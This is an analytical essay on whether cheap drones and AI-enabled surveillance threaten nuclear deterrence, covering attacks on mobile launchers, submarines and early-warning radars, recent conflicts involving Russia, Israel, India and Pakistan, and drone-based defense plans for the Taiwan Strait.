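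Mobile launchers are heavy trucks, each carrying one long-range missile. They lack the protection of a silo, so their safety depends on hiding, which they mostly don't do in peacetime. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep them in garrison, where they are "sitting targets" for an attack without warning. Kristensen and colleagues add that construction delays at some Russian garrisons have left entire brigades on temporary concrete lots.

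A surprise drone raid on the garrisons could therefore do serious damage, but it would have to be far larger than Ukraine's, which took 18 months to get 117 drones into place. If each drone had a 10 percent chance of destroying a launcher, as in the earlier example of parked aircraft, sending ten drones at each of the 198 launchers would leave about 69 intact. Sending 30 at each would leave about eight, which could carry up to 25 warheads between them. The larger attack would take nearly 6,000 drones, and the attacker would have to hide them near every garrison without a discovery at one alerting the others.

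Once the launchers leave, the attacker has to search for them. A launcher that has driven for one hour at 40 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within

π × 40² ≈ 5,000 square kilometers

Two hours after mobile launchers leave a base, an attacker would have to search 20,000 square kilometers around it, and after three hours 45,000. A hundred launchers may be on the move. If they left ten bases in different regions, the attacker would have to search 50,000 square kilometers after one hour and 200,000 after two.

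The number of drones needed does not alone make this search impossible. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour with a camera that covers a strip one kilometer wide would search 100 square kilometers an hour. Two thousand of them could cover 200,000 square kilometers in an hour, and Ukraine can build that many small drones in a few hours. The circles also somewhat overstate the area to be searched, because a heavy launcher cannot drive across lakes or steep hills and will usually stay near a road.

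But the drones would already need to be deep inside Russia, with enough endurance to search and a communications network that could withstand Russian jamming. They would have to recognize launchers under nets, trees or bridges. If the area also held 50,000 ordinary heavy trucks and the software mistook one in a hundred of them for a launcher, it would report 500 false launchers along with the real ones. Russia could add decoys, and it has given at least five mobile missile divisions a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites.

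### Submarines

A submarine in port is exposed to attack. A small flying drone is unlikely to break its hull, but could keep it from going to sea by damaging hatches or other equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Even if Ukraine's explosive drone sub missed, it may have badly damaged* (2025) described an underwater drone attack that December on a conventionally armed Russian submarine at Novorossiysk. Crippling the submarine may have been enough to keep it out of service, since the Black Sea Fleet no longer had anywhere safe to make major repairs.

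Russia seems to take the threat seriously. Kristensen and colleagues cite an Izvestia report that Russia had put up anti-drone nets at Rybachy, a nuclear submarine base on the Pacific. In May 2026 RBC-Ukraine published satellite images of nuclear submarines in port, one of them completely covered by a net. Hoffmann thinks destroying a missile submarine in dock, even one under maintenance, would be a much graver blow than the raid on the bombers, and that Russia would see it as crossing a significant threshold.

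Flying drones cannot reach a submerged submarine. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that some have collided with each other underwater. A submarine that leaves port at only 10 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometers of open sea after a day, and it can stay submerged for months. Underwater drones could search for it, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances.

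A single surviving submarine would be enough for terrible retaliation. Each of Russia's 13 missile submarines carries 16 missiles, probably with four warheads apiece, or 64 in all. If only two were at sea when an attack destroyed the rest of Russia's nuclear forces, Russia could still retaliate with 128 warheads.

### Could AI narrow the search?

Pessimists accept that today's drones could not disarm Russia, but they expect nuclear forces to become easier to find. Trinkunas and Lin, introducing the 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, write that AI-enabled global surveillance, combined with swarms of stealthy autonomous machines and very fast missiles, could put even mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk." They also suggest that an attacker might not think it had to destroy the whole arsenal. If it used only conventional weapons, it might expect the victim to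 hesitate before retaliating with nuclear ones. Relying on that hesitation would be reckless, because the victim would be watching its deterrent disappear, but a leader who already believed war was inevitable might take the risk.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more detailed case. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by about nine-tenths by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several huge projects at once:

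- Radar satellites would watch for mobile launchers and for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface.
- Satellites with lasers would look for submarines at depths of up to 200 meters in clear weather.
- Underwater drones would follow the submarines that the satellites found.
- Around 100,000 interceptors in orbit would stop the missiles that survived.

The last of these would be the most expensive. At the $22 million per satellite that the Congressional Budget Office assumed for Golden Dome, 100,000 satellites would cost $2.2 trillion. A 90 percent saving would reduce this to $220 billion, or $44 billion a year if each satellite lasted five years, which a superpower could afford. The budget office estimated that 7,800 satellites could engage ten missiles launched together, so 100,000 of the same kind might engage about 130. That would be a strong defense against the remnants of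 an arsenal, but most of an intact arsenal would still get through.

Pimpale's conclusion follows if his cost forecast is right, but the forecast is very uncertain. Even if AI improves as fast as he expects, such a network also needs rockets, factories and years of tests at sea, and Pimpale acknowledges that the need for experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up the work. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation until 2028.

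Cheap drones also have only a supporting role in his scenario. They help to track submarines, but nuclear missiles destroy the silos, garrisons and ports. He thinks greater accuracy would allow very small warheads, which would reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack. This is a reason to worry about AI and nuclear weapons, but not evidence that large numbers of conventional drones could disarm a nuclear power.

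The targeted country could also take countermeasures. Winter-Levy points out that navies can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home and use the same kinds of sensor to protect them. Trinkunas and Lin note that protesters in Hong Kong dazzled surveillance cameras with handheld lasers, and suggest that states could deceive military surveillance in similar ways or corrupt an enemy's AI training data. Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys for mobile launchers fairly quickly, but expects the country with better AI to develop countermeasures faster.

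An attacker needs all its methods to work on the same day, because a single successful countermeasure could save a few of the defender's missiles. Lalwani asked whether a president would unquestioningly trust an AI system that purported to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president could not test the system's results without starting the war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that machine learning might help find launchers and submarines, but that a disarming strike requires knowing their positions in real time and tracking them until the weapons arrive.

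The political scientist Matthew Kroenig is skeptical for a different reason. In a 2021 article that Trinkunas and Lin cite, he doubted that emerging technology would outweigh politics and geopolitics in determining the risk of nuclear war. Cold War history gives him some support. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack, but it is unclear from the record whether its leaders doubted that the plan would work or simply did not want a nuclear war.

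Kroenig's argument is less reassuring once politics has produced a crisis. A government may act on the fear of being disarmed long before anyone can disarm it. Pimpale expects a country falling behind to build more weapons, rely more on launching at the first warning, and perhaps sabotage its rival's AI projects or even attack its data centers. Such a preventive attack could happen even if the satellites would never have worked.

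### Warning radars and command links

Drones are more dangerous to the systems that warn a government of an attack and carry its orders. A large warning radar cannot move and, like the missile defense radars that Iran attacked, is easy to damage. Armed forces also use many of these systems for conventional war, so an enemy has a reason to attack them even if it is not planning a nuclear strike.

James Acton calls this overlap entanglement. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) describes "incidental attacks," in which one side hits a radar, satellite or communications link to gain an advantage in a conventional war and also weakens the other side's nuclear command system. Acton thought the risk was growing because conventional weapons were improving, militaries were using more systems for both conventional and nuclear missions, and war plans increasingly called for attacks on those systems.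 The United States had also cut back on spares and backups to save money.

Acton (2018) identifies two ways, besides ordinary crisis instability, that an incidental attack could lead to nuclear war. In "misinterpreted warning," the victim mistakes a conventional strike for preparation for a nuclear one. In the "damage-limitation window," a state hopes to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying missiles before launch or shooting them down. If it is losing the sensors it needs to do that, it may feel pressure to act while it still can.

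Ukrainian drone attacks partly tested these ideas in May 2024, when they targeted two sites in the system that would warn Russia of a nuclear missile attack. Liang (2024) reported in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* that the first attack, on May 22, damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. The second attack, on a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory, left signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar itself.

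Ukrainian officials told reporters that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces, missiles and drones. This is plausible for the Armavir radar. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, calculated that it could probably see American-supplied ballistic missiles over Crimea and a small part of southern Ukraine. But he thought hitting the radar had only a modest military benefit, because those missiles had been getting through anyway. The officials' claim is not plausible for the Orsk radar, which was too far away to help Russia in the war.

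Acton argued that everyone, including Russia's enemies, is safer if Russia can trust its radars. Working radars can show Russia that no missiles are coming, which lets it wait. If some are damaged, it may fear that an American strike would destroy its silos before it detected the attack, and may react to weaker evidence, like Schelling's radar operator. Russia's system had some redundancy, so the two attacks probably did little harm to its performance. Acton worried more that Moscow would expect further attacks, or would believe that Washington had ordered them. The United States shared enough of this concern to raise it officially with Ukraine.

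Russia's deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical" response, but no nuclear escalation followed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that the reaction to Spider's Web was also muted at first. Yet the damaged aircraft included some used for nuclear command and control, according to Ukrainian assessments cited in Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*.

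This fits the argument of Kroenig and Massa in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* They reject the "use it or lose it" logic behind entanglement theory, in which a government fires its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. States have often used dual-capable systems in war, they point out, without causing nuclear escalation. They argue that such systems may even strengthen deterrence.

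Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Suppose Russia thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a nuclear attack is coming, and that an enemy planning one would hit warning radars first 90 percent of the time. If an enemy fighting only a conventional war would hit them 5 percent of the time, an attack on a radar should raise Russia's estimate to about 15 percent. If a conventional attacker would hit them half the time, the estimate should rise only to about 2 percent. Cheap drones could make conventional attacks on radars more common and therefore less alarming, though they would also disable more radars.

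The Ukrainian cases are weak evidence about a war between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see its drone attacks as the start of a nuclear strike unless it thought the United States was behind them. Russia would find the same damage to one of its radars much harder to dismiss during a direct war with NATO.

Governments can reduce this danger on their own. Acton suggested making commanders aware that an attack on a shared system may have a purely conventional purpose, and putting a senior official in charge of checking war plans for such risks. States could also build systems that an enemy has less reason to hit, or that keep working after an attack. He noted that Russia would find it provocative if NATO stationed more troops in the Baltic states, but that doing so would reduce NATO's need to strike command systems deep inside Russia to buy time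 for reinforcements.

### Smaller arsenals

Russia and the United States have so many launchers that an attacker would almost certainly miss some. An attacker would be more likely to destroy all of a smaller nuclear power's launchers. The next table shows the chance of destroying every launcher, assuming that each one's survival is independent of the others'.

| Number of launchers | 90% chance of destroying each | 95% chance | 99% chance |
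|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
| 198 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 14% |

A small territory can make launchers easier to find. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometers, so the circle in which a launcher could be hiding stops growing after about five hours, when it is as large as the country. Mountains and tunnels partly offset this, and the attacker would still have to find every launcher. The assumption that each launcher is found or missed independently also matters more for a small force. If all 20 launchers were in two garrisons, one spy could expose half of them, but all 20 could escape if the garrisons received a warning.

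Where a country keeps its nuclear weapons can matter more than how many it has. Britain has far fewer warheads than Russia, but it keeps them all on submarines, so drones could not disarm it unless they could find a submarine at sea. Pakistan and North Korea keep most of their weapons on land, where drones have a better chance of reaching them. A small arsenal may also deter an attack even if very few weapons would survive, because an attacker that is 82 percent sure of destroying all of a country's 20 launchers still faces nearly a one-in-five chance of losing a city.

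That may be enough to deter a cautious attacker without reassuring the country that owns the launchers. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that states are most likely to accept risky forms of automation when they fear for their ability to retaliate. Trinkunas and Lin expect some states to let field commanders launch without further orders, in case an attack cuts them off from the capital. A government with 20 launchers and drones overhead has more reason than Russia to take either step. It also has more reason to send its launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis, which its enemy may interpret as preparation to fire.

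## Whether nuclear weapons still deter cheap conventional attacks

A country can be safe from a disarming strike and still be unable to deter drones. Russia had threatened to answer attacks on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine still struck its bombers in June 2025, though Russia kept almost all its nuclear launchers. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary-general of NATO, built a wider argument on such cases in her June 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*.

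Gottemoeller argues that deterrence by punishment is weakening because states and armed groups are increasingly willing to attack nuclear powers with conventional weapons, expecting no nuclear reply. She wants governments to spend more on deterrence by denial, such as air defenses around nuclear bases, and less on new nuclear weapons. She also advises countries thinking about building a bomb to reconsider, since Russia's huge arsenal and Israel's undeclared one have not prevented drone and missile attacks. Her main cases, which are Russia, Israel, and India and Pakistan, support her argument to different degrees.

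### What Russia threatened and what it did

President Vladimir Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists conditions that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces." This condition was already in the 2020 doctrine, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Another condition is reliable data on a "massive launch" of aircraft, missiles or other aerial vehicles, explicitly including drones, that cross the Russian border. The doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state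 supports it, which could describe Ukraine and its Western backers.

CSIS concluded that the bomber raid met the condition about infrastructure. That is debatable, because Russia lost only about 1 percent of its launchers, which hardly disrupted its ability to retaliate. The condition about massive launches did not apply to the raid, since the drones took off inside Russia, but it does seem to describe Ukraine's larger nightly attacks. Under the doctrine, these conditions only make nuclear use possible, and uncertainty about the scale, time and place of a response is one of its listed principles. Russia therefore broke no promise by holding back, though its threat becomes less frightening each time it does so.

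Some observers never took the wording of Russia's nuclear doctrine very seriously. Boris Bondarev, a Russian diplomat who resigned over the invasion of Ukraine, told The Moscow Times (2024) that "no one will recall any doctrine" if it comes to using nuclear weapons. Starchak (2024), in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?*, argued that Russia's red lines are visible only on the battlefield.

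Russia's response to earlier attacks gave Ukraine reason to expect restraint. CSIS found that Moscow responded with routine statements when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in July and August 2023. According to Gottemoeller, Russia attacked Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles after the 2025 raid but did not resume its overt nuclear threats. Russia had launched 472 drones at Ukraine the night before the raid, so its retaliation looked much like its ordinary campaign.

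Moscow has reacted more sharply when it believed the West was involved in an attack. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles at targets in Russia, Russia launched a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. Threats aimed at the West have had some success. Trinkunas and Lin write that Putin's manipulation of nuclear uncertainty led the Biden administration to signal clearer limits on the weapons it would provide, which slowed supplies. This encouraged Ukraine to put more effort into building its own long-range drones and cruise missiles, which Russia's nuclear threats have not stopped.

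### The missiles that landed near Dimona

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Most analysts think it has them and that its reactor near Dimona produced the plutonium for them. In early March 2026, soon after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, an Iranian official said Iran would target an Israeli nuclear site if its enemies sought regime change, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 3/5/26* (2026).

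On March 21, hours after a strike on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, Iranian missiles hit the Israeli towns of Dimona and Arad. Israel had been unable to intercept the missiles, according to *Israel says 'war is not close to ending'* (Magdy, Lidman and Lawless, 2026). NDTV's *Iran's Missile Strike On Dimona Stress-Tests Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* reported that nearly 200 people were hurt. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no indication of damage to the nuclear research center near Dimona and no reports of abnormal radiation (L'Orient Today, *IAEA says no damage reported at Israel's Dimona nuclear site*, 2026).

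The towns Iran hit are about 20 and 35 kilometers from the nuclear research center, though Gottemoeller writes that Iran targeted the reactor itself. Iran may have aimed at the reactor and missed, or it may have chosen the towns as a warning. NDTV leans toward a warning, arguing that a strike on Dimona sent a message even without hitting the nuclear site. If so, Iran chose not to attack the most dangerous target, possibly in part because it feared a nuclear response.

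The case is also a hard test for any deterrent because Iran was already under attack and its supreme leader was dead, so its government had less to lose than one deciding whether to start a war. The BESA Center's *After the Iran War* argues that an attack on the reactor could lead Israel to escalate to nuclear war even against a state without nuclear weapons. The March strike did not test that claim, since nothing is known to have hit the reactor. It also provides little evidence about cheap drones, because Iran used missiles.

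### Four days in May 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so their conflict is the closest of these cases to a crisis between major powers. On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India attacked two weeks later. The table draws on Christopher Clary's early account, *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), and on Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*.

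| May 2025 | What India did | What Pakistan did |
|---|---|---|
| May 7 | Struck nine sites that it linked to militants | Apparently shot down several Indian aircraft |
| Night of May 7–8 and next morning | Attacked air-defense radars with drones | Sent more than 300 drones |
| Night of May 8–9 | Sent armed drones against four air-defense sites | Sent about 600 drones |
| Night of May 9–10 and next morning | Hit air bases with missiles and drones | Fired short-range ballistic missiles and large attack drones |

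Many of the Pakistani drones were cheap decoys. Ladwig thinks Pakistan wanted to strain India's defenses and make Indian crews switch on their radars, revealing their locations. The drones did very little damage. India answered with Harpy and Harop drones, Israeli designs that circle over an area until they find a target such as a radar.

India described its reply as in the same domain and of the same intensity, but it did not look that way from Pakistan. The Pakistani military publicly denied sending any drones, so the Pakistani public saw the Indian response as a new attack. Clary adds that even Pakistanis who doubted the denial may have thought strikes around Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, were out of proportion to raids on smaller Indian cities. Each radar India destroyed also left Pakistan less able to stop a bigger attack, and on May 10 India hit air bases across the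 country.

On May 8 Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business." But the next day he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, after the administration received what CNN described as alarming intelligence. By Clary's chronology, the call came before the heaviest strikes, so something else must have worried Washington. He suggests that U.S. officials may have seen preparations to fire missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, though he has no direct evidence of either. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) puts the events in the opposite order, with the fighting intensifying before outsiders became alarmed.

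India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on May 10, after fewer than 200 deaths by Clary's count. He credits the United States with a major role. Ladwig puts more weight on both governments' belief that they had achieved enough to stop without losing face. These explanations are compatible, and BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) describes how both outside powers and face-saving stories helped calm the crisis.

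Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting between India and Pakistan. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* notes that Pakistan's nuclear posture is meant to deter threats at every level of escalation. India still struck deep into Pakistan's most populous province. But nuclear weapons probably helped end the fighting. Gottemoeller herself says the fear of nuclear use brings outside powers in quickly, and few other four-day clashes would have received so much attention from Washington.

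### Why this is an old problem

States launched limited attacks on nuclear powers long before cheap drones existed. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which most historians think already had nuclear weapons, to recover land they had lost in 1967. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain and sank several British warships in the war that followed. Britain retook the islands with conventional forces.

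The attackers in both wars had limited aims. Argentina wanted islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants and had little reason to expect a nuclear war over them. Egypt planned to take a strip of land east of the Suez Canal, not to destroy Israel. Egypt may have limited its aims because it feared Israel's nuclear weapons, or because its army was reluctant to advance beyond the range of its air defenses.

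The idea of a "defeat" implies that nuclear weapons once deterred such attacks, and this history gives reason to doubt that. But weaker countries can now strike farther away. Argentina could sink British ships in the South Atlantic but could not bomb airfields in Britain, whereas Ukraine could burn Russian bombers in Siberia.

The stability-instability paradox is one explanation for limited attacks between nuclear powers. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described it in 1965, and Robert Jervis later developed it. If two countries can each retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither wants a nuclear war. Each may then feel safer starting a smaller fight, because it expects the other to avoid using nuclear weapons too. Ladwig cites statistical studies that fit this explanation. In them, pairs of nuclear-armed states have more crises but are less likely to let a dispute grow into full-scale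 war.

The paradox describes India and Pakistan well, but it doesn't strictly apply to Ukraine or Iran, which cannot threaten nuclear retaliation. A simpler explanation for their attacks is that using a nuclear weapon in response to a limited raid would probably harm the nuclear power much more than the raid did. According to Gottemoeller, Putin came close to using tactical nuclear weapons in 2022, when his troops were being routed, but held back after advice from his generals and pressure from China and India. He would have had even less reason to use nuclear weapons in retaliation for the loss of a few bombers.

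Nuclear weapons still seem to deter much larger attacks. NATO and Russia have avoided fighting each other directly through more than four years of war in Ukraine, even though NATO countries arm Ukraine. Gottemoeller acknowledges this, and points out that Russia attacks Western weapons shipments only after they have crossed into Ukraine. About 20 Russian drones did enter Poland in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down, but neither side went further. Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* describes this as the normal pattern, in which nuclear rivals compete within limits and work hard to avoid catastrophe when they get too close to war.

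### How much past restraint proves

An attack that draws no nuclear response shows only that the nuclear threshold, if one exists, lies above that attack, although each such attack makes the threat seem less credible. Suppose an attacker ranks attacks by severity from 0 to 100 and knows that the threshold lies somewhere on that scale, with every point equally likely.

| Most severe attack so far | Next attack | Chance that it crosses the threshold |
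|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 50 | 17% |
| 70 | 80 | 33% |
| 80 | 90 | 50% |

The steps are all the same size, but the risk grows with each one because fewer higher levels remain where the threshold could be. An attacker who treats each success as proof of a bluff would become more confident as the next step became more dangerous. These figures hold only if a threshold exists. If there were an even chance that no attack on the scale would bring a nuclear response, the risk would rise only from 5 percent on the first step to about 8 percent on the last.

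A state's actual threshold for nuclear retaliation also varies with circumstances. Russia lost bombers to a Ukrainian raid in 2025 while its army was advancing, and its leaders might have reacted differently during the retreats of 2022. They might also judge the same raid more harshly if the United States carried it out. Russian restraint toward Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to how Russia or China would respond to American drones over their nuclear bases.

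### A safer way to respond, or a habit of testing limits

People who study South Asia disagree about whether drones make escalation easier to control. The BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* reports an argument that sending drones instead of fighter jets or heavy missiles is a "lower-level military option." A government under pressure to act can retaliate without risking a pilot's death or capture. In wargame experiments, players have also retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. Trinkunas and Lin similarly say that precise conventional weapons in general give leaders a way to respond without crossing the nuclear threshold.

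The opposing worry is that governments use an option more often when it seems safe. *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025*, a 2026 article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reports that India and Pakistan now believe they can escalate conventionally without breaching the nuclear threshold. An earlier Dawn column, *Crisis brakes* (2025), warned that drones crowd the early stages of escalation and that the later stages offer no way out. Ladwig calls drones a central source of escalation in the 2025 conflict because they blur the line between reconnaissance, harassment and attack, and leave less time to decide how to respond. Humayun (2026), in *Looking Ahead*, adds that the drones killed or injured civilians and made each population more afraid of the other country.

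Both views could be right, because a weapon that carries less risk per strike can still raise the total risk if leaders use it more often. Suppose a missile strike has a 5 percent chance of starting an uncontrolled escalation and a drone strike has a 1 percent chance. Ten missile strikes would carry a combined risk of about 40 percent. Ten drone strikes would carry about 10 percent, but 60 would carry about 45 percent. In this example, drones increase the total risk if leaders use them more than about five times as often as they would have used missiles.

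The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan fits either view. For two nights the two countries mainly sent drones at each other's territory, and neither side's crewed aircraft crossed the border at any point in the conflict. Clary attributes the lack of crossings to the danger from air defenses, so it is weak evidence of political restraint. He also thinks the crisis could have ended on May 7, when India had hit its targets and Pakistan had apparently shot down Indian aircraft. Pakistan continued, and drones gave it a cheap way to do so while denying that it had. Without drones, it might have fired ballistic missiles two days earlier or it might have stopped, and one conflict is not enough to show which was more likely.

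The denials were more clearly harmful. A limited response works as a signal only if the other side, and often its public, can see what prompted it. A government that wants to use drones to keep a crisis under control therefore has reason to admit sending them, even though deniability is part of their appeal.

### Promising not to attack nuclear sites

Gottemoeller wants states to promise not to attack nuclear power plants or military nuclear facilities with conventional weapons. The promise could begin with the areas around stored warheads, then cover all military nuclear sites, and eventually include every country. She also wants nuclear powers to reconsider threats like those in Russia's doctrine. She argues that if such threats prove empty, they either lose their force or put leaders under unbearable pressure to carry them out.

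A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan provides a precedent. Each country agreed not to attack the other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every New Year's Day. There is no public evidence that either attacked a listed site in May 2025. However, the lists are secret, so outsiders cannot confirm this, and both countries had other good reasons not to attack reactors.

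The same conflict also exposed a gap in the agreement, which covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material but does not mention warheads or air bases. According to Ladwig, satellite images confirmed Indian strikes on the entrances to an underground complex near Sargodha Air Base, which reportedly houses part of Pakistan's warhead stockpile. He found no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, but Pakistan could not have ruled that out while the missiles were landing.

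Closing the gap would be difficult because the same bases often serve conventional and nuclear forces. Russia's bombers could carry nuclear weapons, but they were also firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. A promise that covered their bases would have barred Ukraine from striking the aircraft that were attacking it. It would also reward any country that parked its conventional bombers beside its nuclear ones. An exception for aircraft taking part in a conventional war would be fairer to the country under attack, but it would have permitted the June 2025 raid.

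A list of warhead stores or the hiding places of mobile missiles would also help an enemy plan a disarming strike. Listing power reactors gives little away, because neighbors usually know where they are. Israel could not list its weapons sites without admitting that it has weapons. States could instead promise to avoid any site that is obviously nuclear, but they would have to agree on what counts and how close an attack may come. The nearest of Iran's missiles landed about 20 kilometers from the Negev research center. Gottemoeller counts that as an attack on the reactor, but Iran could plausibly say that it had kept its distance.

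Governments at war have shown little respect for the existing norm against attacking nuclear facilities. On March 2, 2026, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, appealed for no armed attacks on such facilities (ANVS's *IAEA no elevated radiation in countries around Iran* (2026)). The strikes on Natanz and Dimona followed less than three weeks later. At the end of the month, Russia's state nuclear company warned that continuing strikes put Iran's working reactor at Bushehr at growing risk, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026).

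If most states kept a promise not to attack nuclear sites, such attacks would become rarer, so any that did occur would look more like the start of a nuclear war, as in the earlier example of attacks on warning radars. The promise would still be worthwhile if it prevented enough attacks to outweigh the greater alarm each remaining one would cause. That is most likely for warning radars far from the fighting and for warhead stores, because an attacker gives up little by leaving them alone.

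Gottemoeller also recommends air defenses and shelters, and there is good reason to, because they don't depend on an enemy keeping its word. But they don't reliably deter attacks either. Iran fired at Dimona even though Israel has some of the most elaborate missile defenses in the world.

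## Whether cheap mass steadies or unsettles the Taiwan Strait

Taiwan depends on deterrence by denial more than most governments do. It has no nuclear weapons, and the United States has long refused to say whether it would fight for the island. China claims Taiwan and reserves the right to take it by force. An invasion fleet would have to cross about 170 kilometers of water, where thousands of cheap drones could attack it. But drones could also help China cripple Taiwan's defenses, or American bases nearby, in the first hours of a war.

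### A hellscape in four layers

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to give other forces time to arrive. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) argue that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. American drones would have to come from farther away, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them.

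Under their plan, Taiwan's forces would hide, move around and put out decoys during the opening bombardment, then attack once the Chinese fleet set out. They would not try to stop the bombardment, because Chinese ballistic missiles would quickly overwhelm Taiwan's missile defenses.

| Layer | Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, explosive boats, underwater drones, some cruise missiles | Damage large ships and use up their interceptors |
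| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Mines laid by drones, salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones | Scatter and sink landing craft |
| Final run | Last 5 km | First-person-view drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft within sight of shore |
| Beach | On the shore | Small drones, mines, antitank missiles, armed ground robots | Pin down the troops who land |

Chinese jamming would probably block satellite navigation and most radio links, so the outer layer would have to work with only the fleet's approximate position and heading. The drones would travel to that area on their own and attack any ship they met. A flying drone with a 50- to 100-kilogram warhead would be unlikely to sink a large ship, but it could wreck the radar or communications and put the ship out of the operation. A drone boat with 180 kilograms of explosives would strike at the waterline and might sink the ship.

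China's large amphibious ships would stop in the middle layer and send troops ahead in landing craft defended only by guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Drones would lay mines in their path and lay more whenever the Chinese cleared a lane. Taiwan does not yet have all the weapons this requires. Its current sea mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kilograms, too much for most drones, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want it to develop one of 50 to 100 kilograms. They also want a missile, similar to an Iranian design, that would circle over the minelayers and attack Chinese aircraft.

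The last five kilometers to shore look most like the fighting in Ukraine. Because the beaches are small, landing craft would come in waves of about 20, and they would take about ten minutes to reach the shore. Drone operators could see the craft directly, and terminal guidance would help if jamming cut the link to the drones.

### How many ships the drones might stop

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that 100 drones like the Shahed and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, fired together, would damage about ten ships. They multiply four rough probabilities: that the weapon works, that it gets through and hits, that it hits a ship no other weapon has hit, and that the hit disables or sinks the ship.

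Drones: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.5 ships

Missiles: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 50 = 7.9 ships

The Chinese navy has more than 140 major surface warships, so one such attack would barely weaken it. But using 40 drones to disable a ship is still a good trade, because at $35,000 apiece they would cost $1.4 million. One missile is about as effective as six drones, so it would be the better buy only if it cost less than about $220,000. Even the US Navy's planned "low-cost" cruise missile would cost almost twice that.

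The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* argues that drones for war at sea are much more expensive because they have to fly farther, carry bigger warheads and resist stronger jamming than most drones in Ukraine. Pettyjohn and Campbell partly agree. They doubt that the cameras that guide Ukrainian drones would work well over open water, and think each drone would need a small radar. If the radar doubled the price of each drone, disabling a ship would cost $2.8 million, still far less than building a warship. The added parts are a bigger problem for production, since Taiwan would have to make or import each one without relying on China.

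The estimate is more sensitive to the defenses the drones meet. It also starts with drones already in the air, so it leaves out any that China destroys on the ground. The next table applies the same method to a stock of 1,000 drones.

| Assumption | Ships disabled |
|---|---|
| All drones survive to launch, and half of the working ones get through and hit | 25 |
| China destroys half of the drones before launch | 12 or 13 |
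| All survive to launch, but only a tenth get through and hit | 5 |
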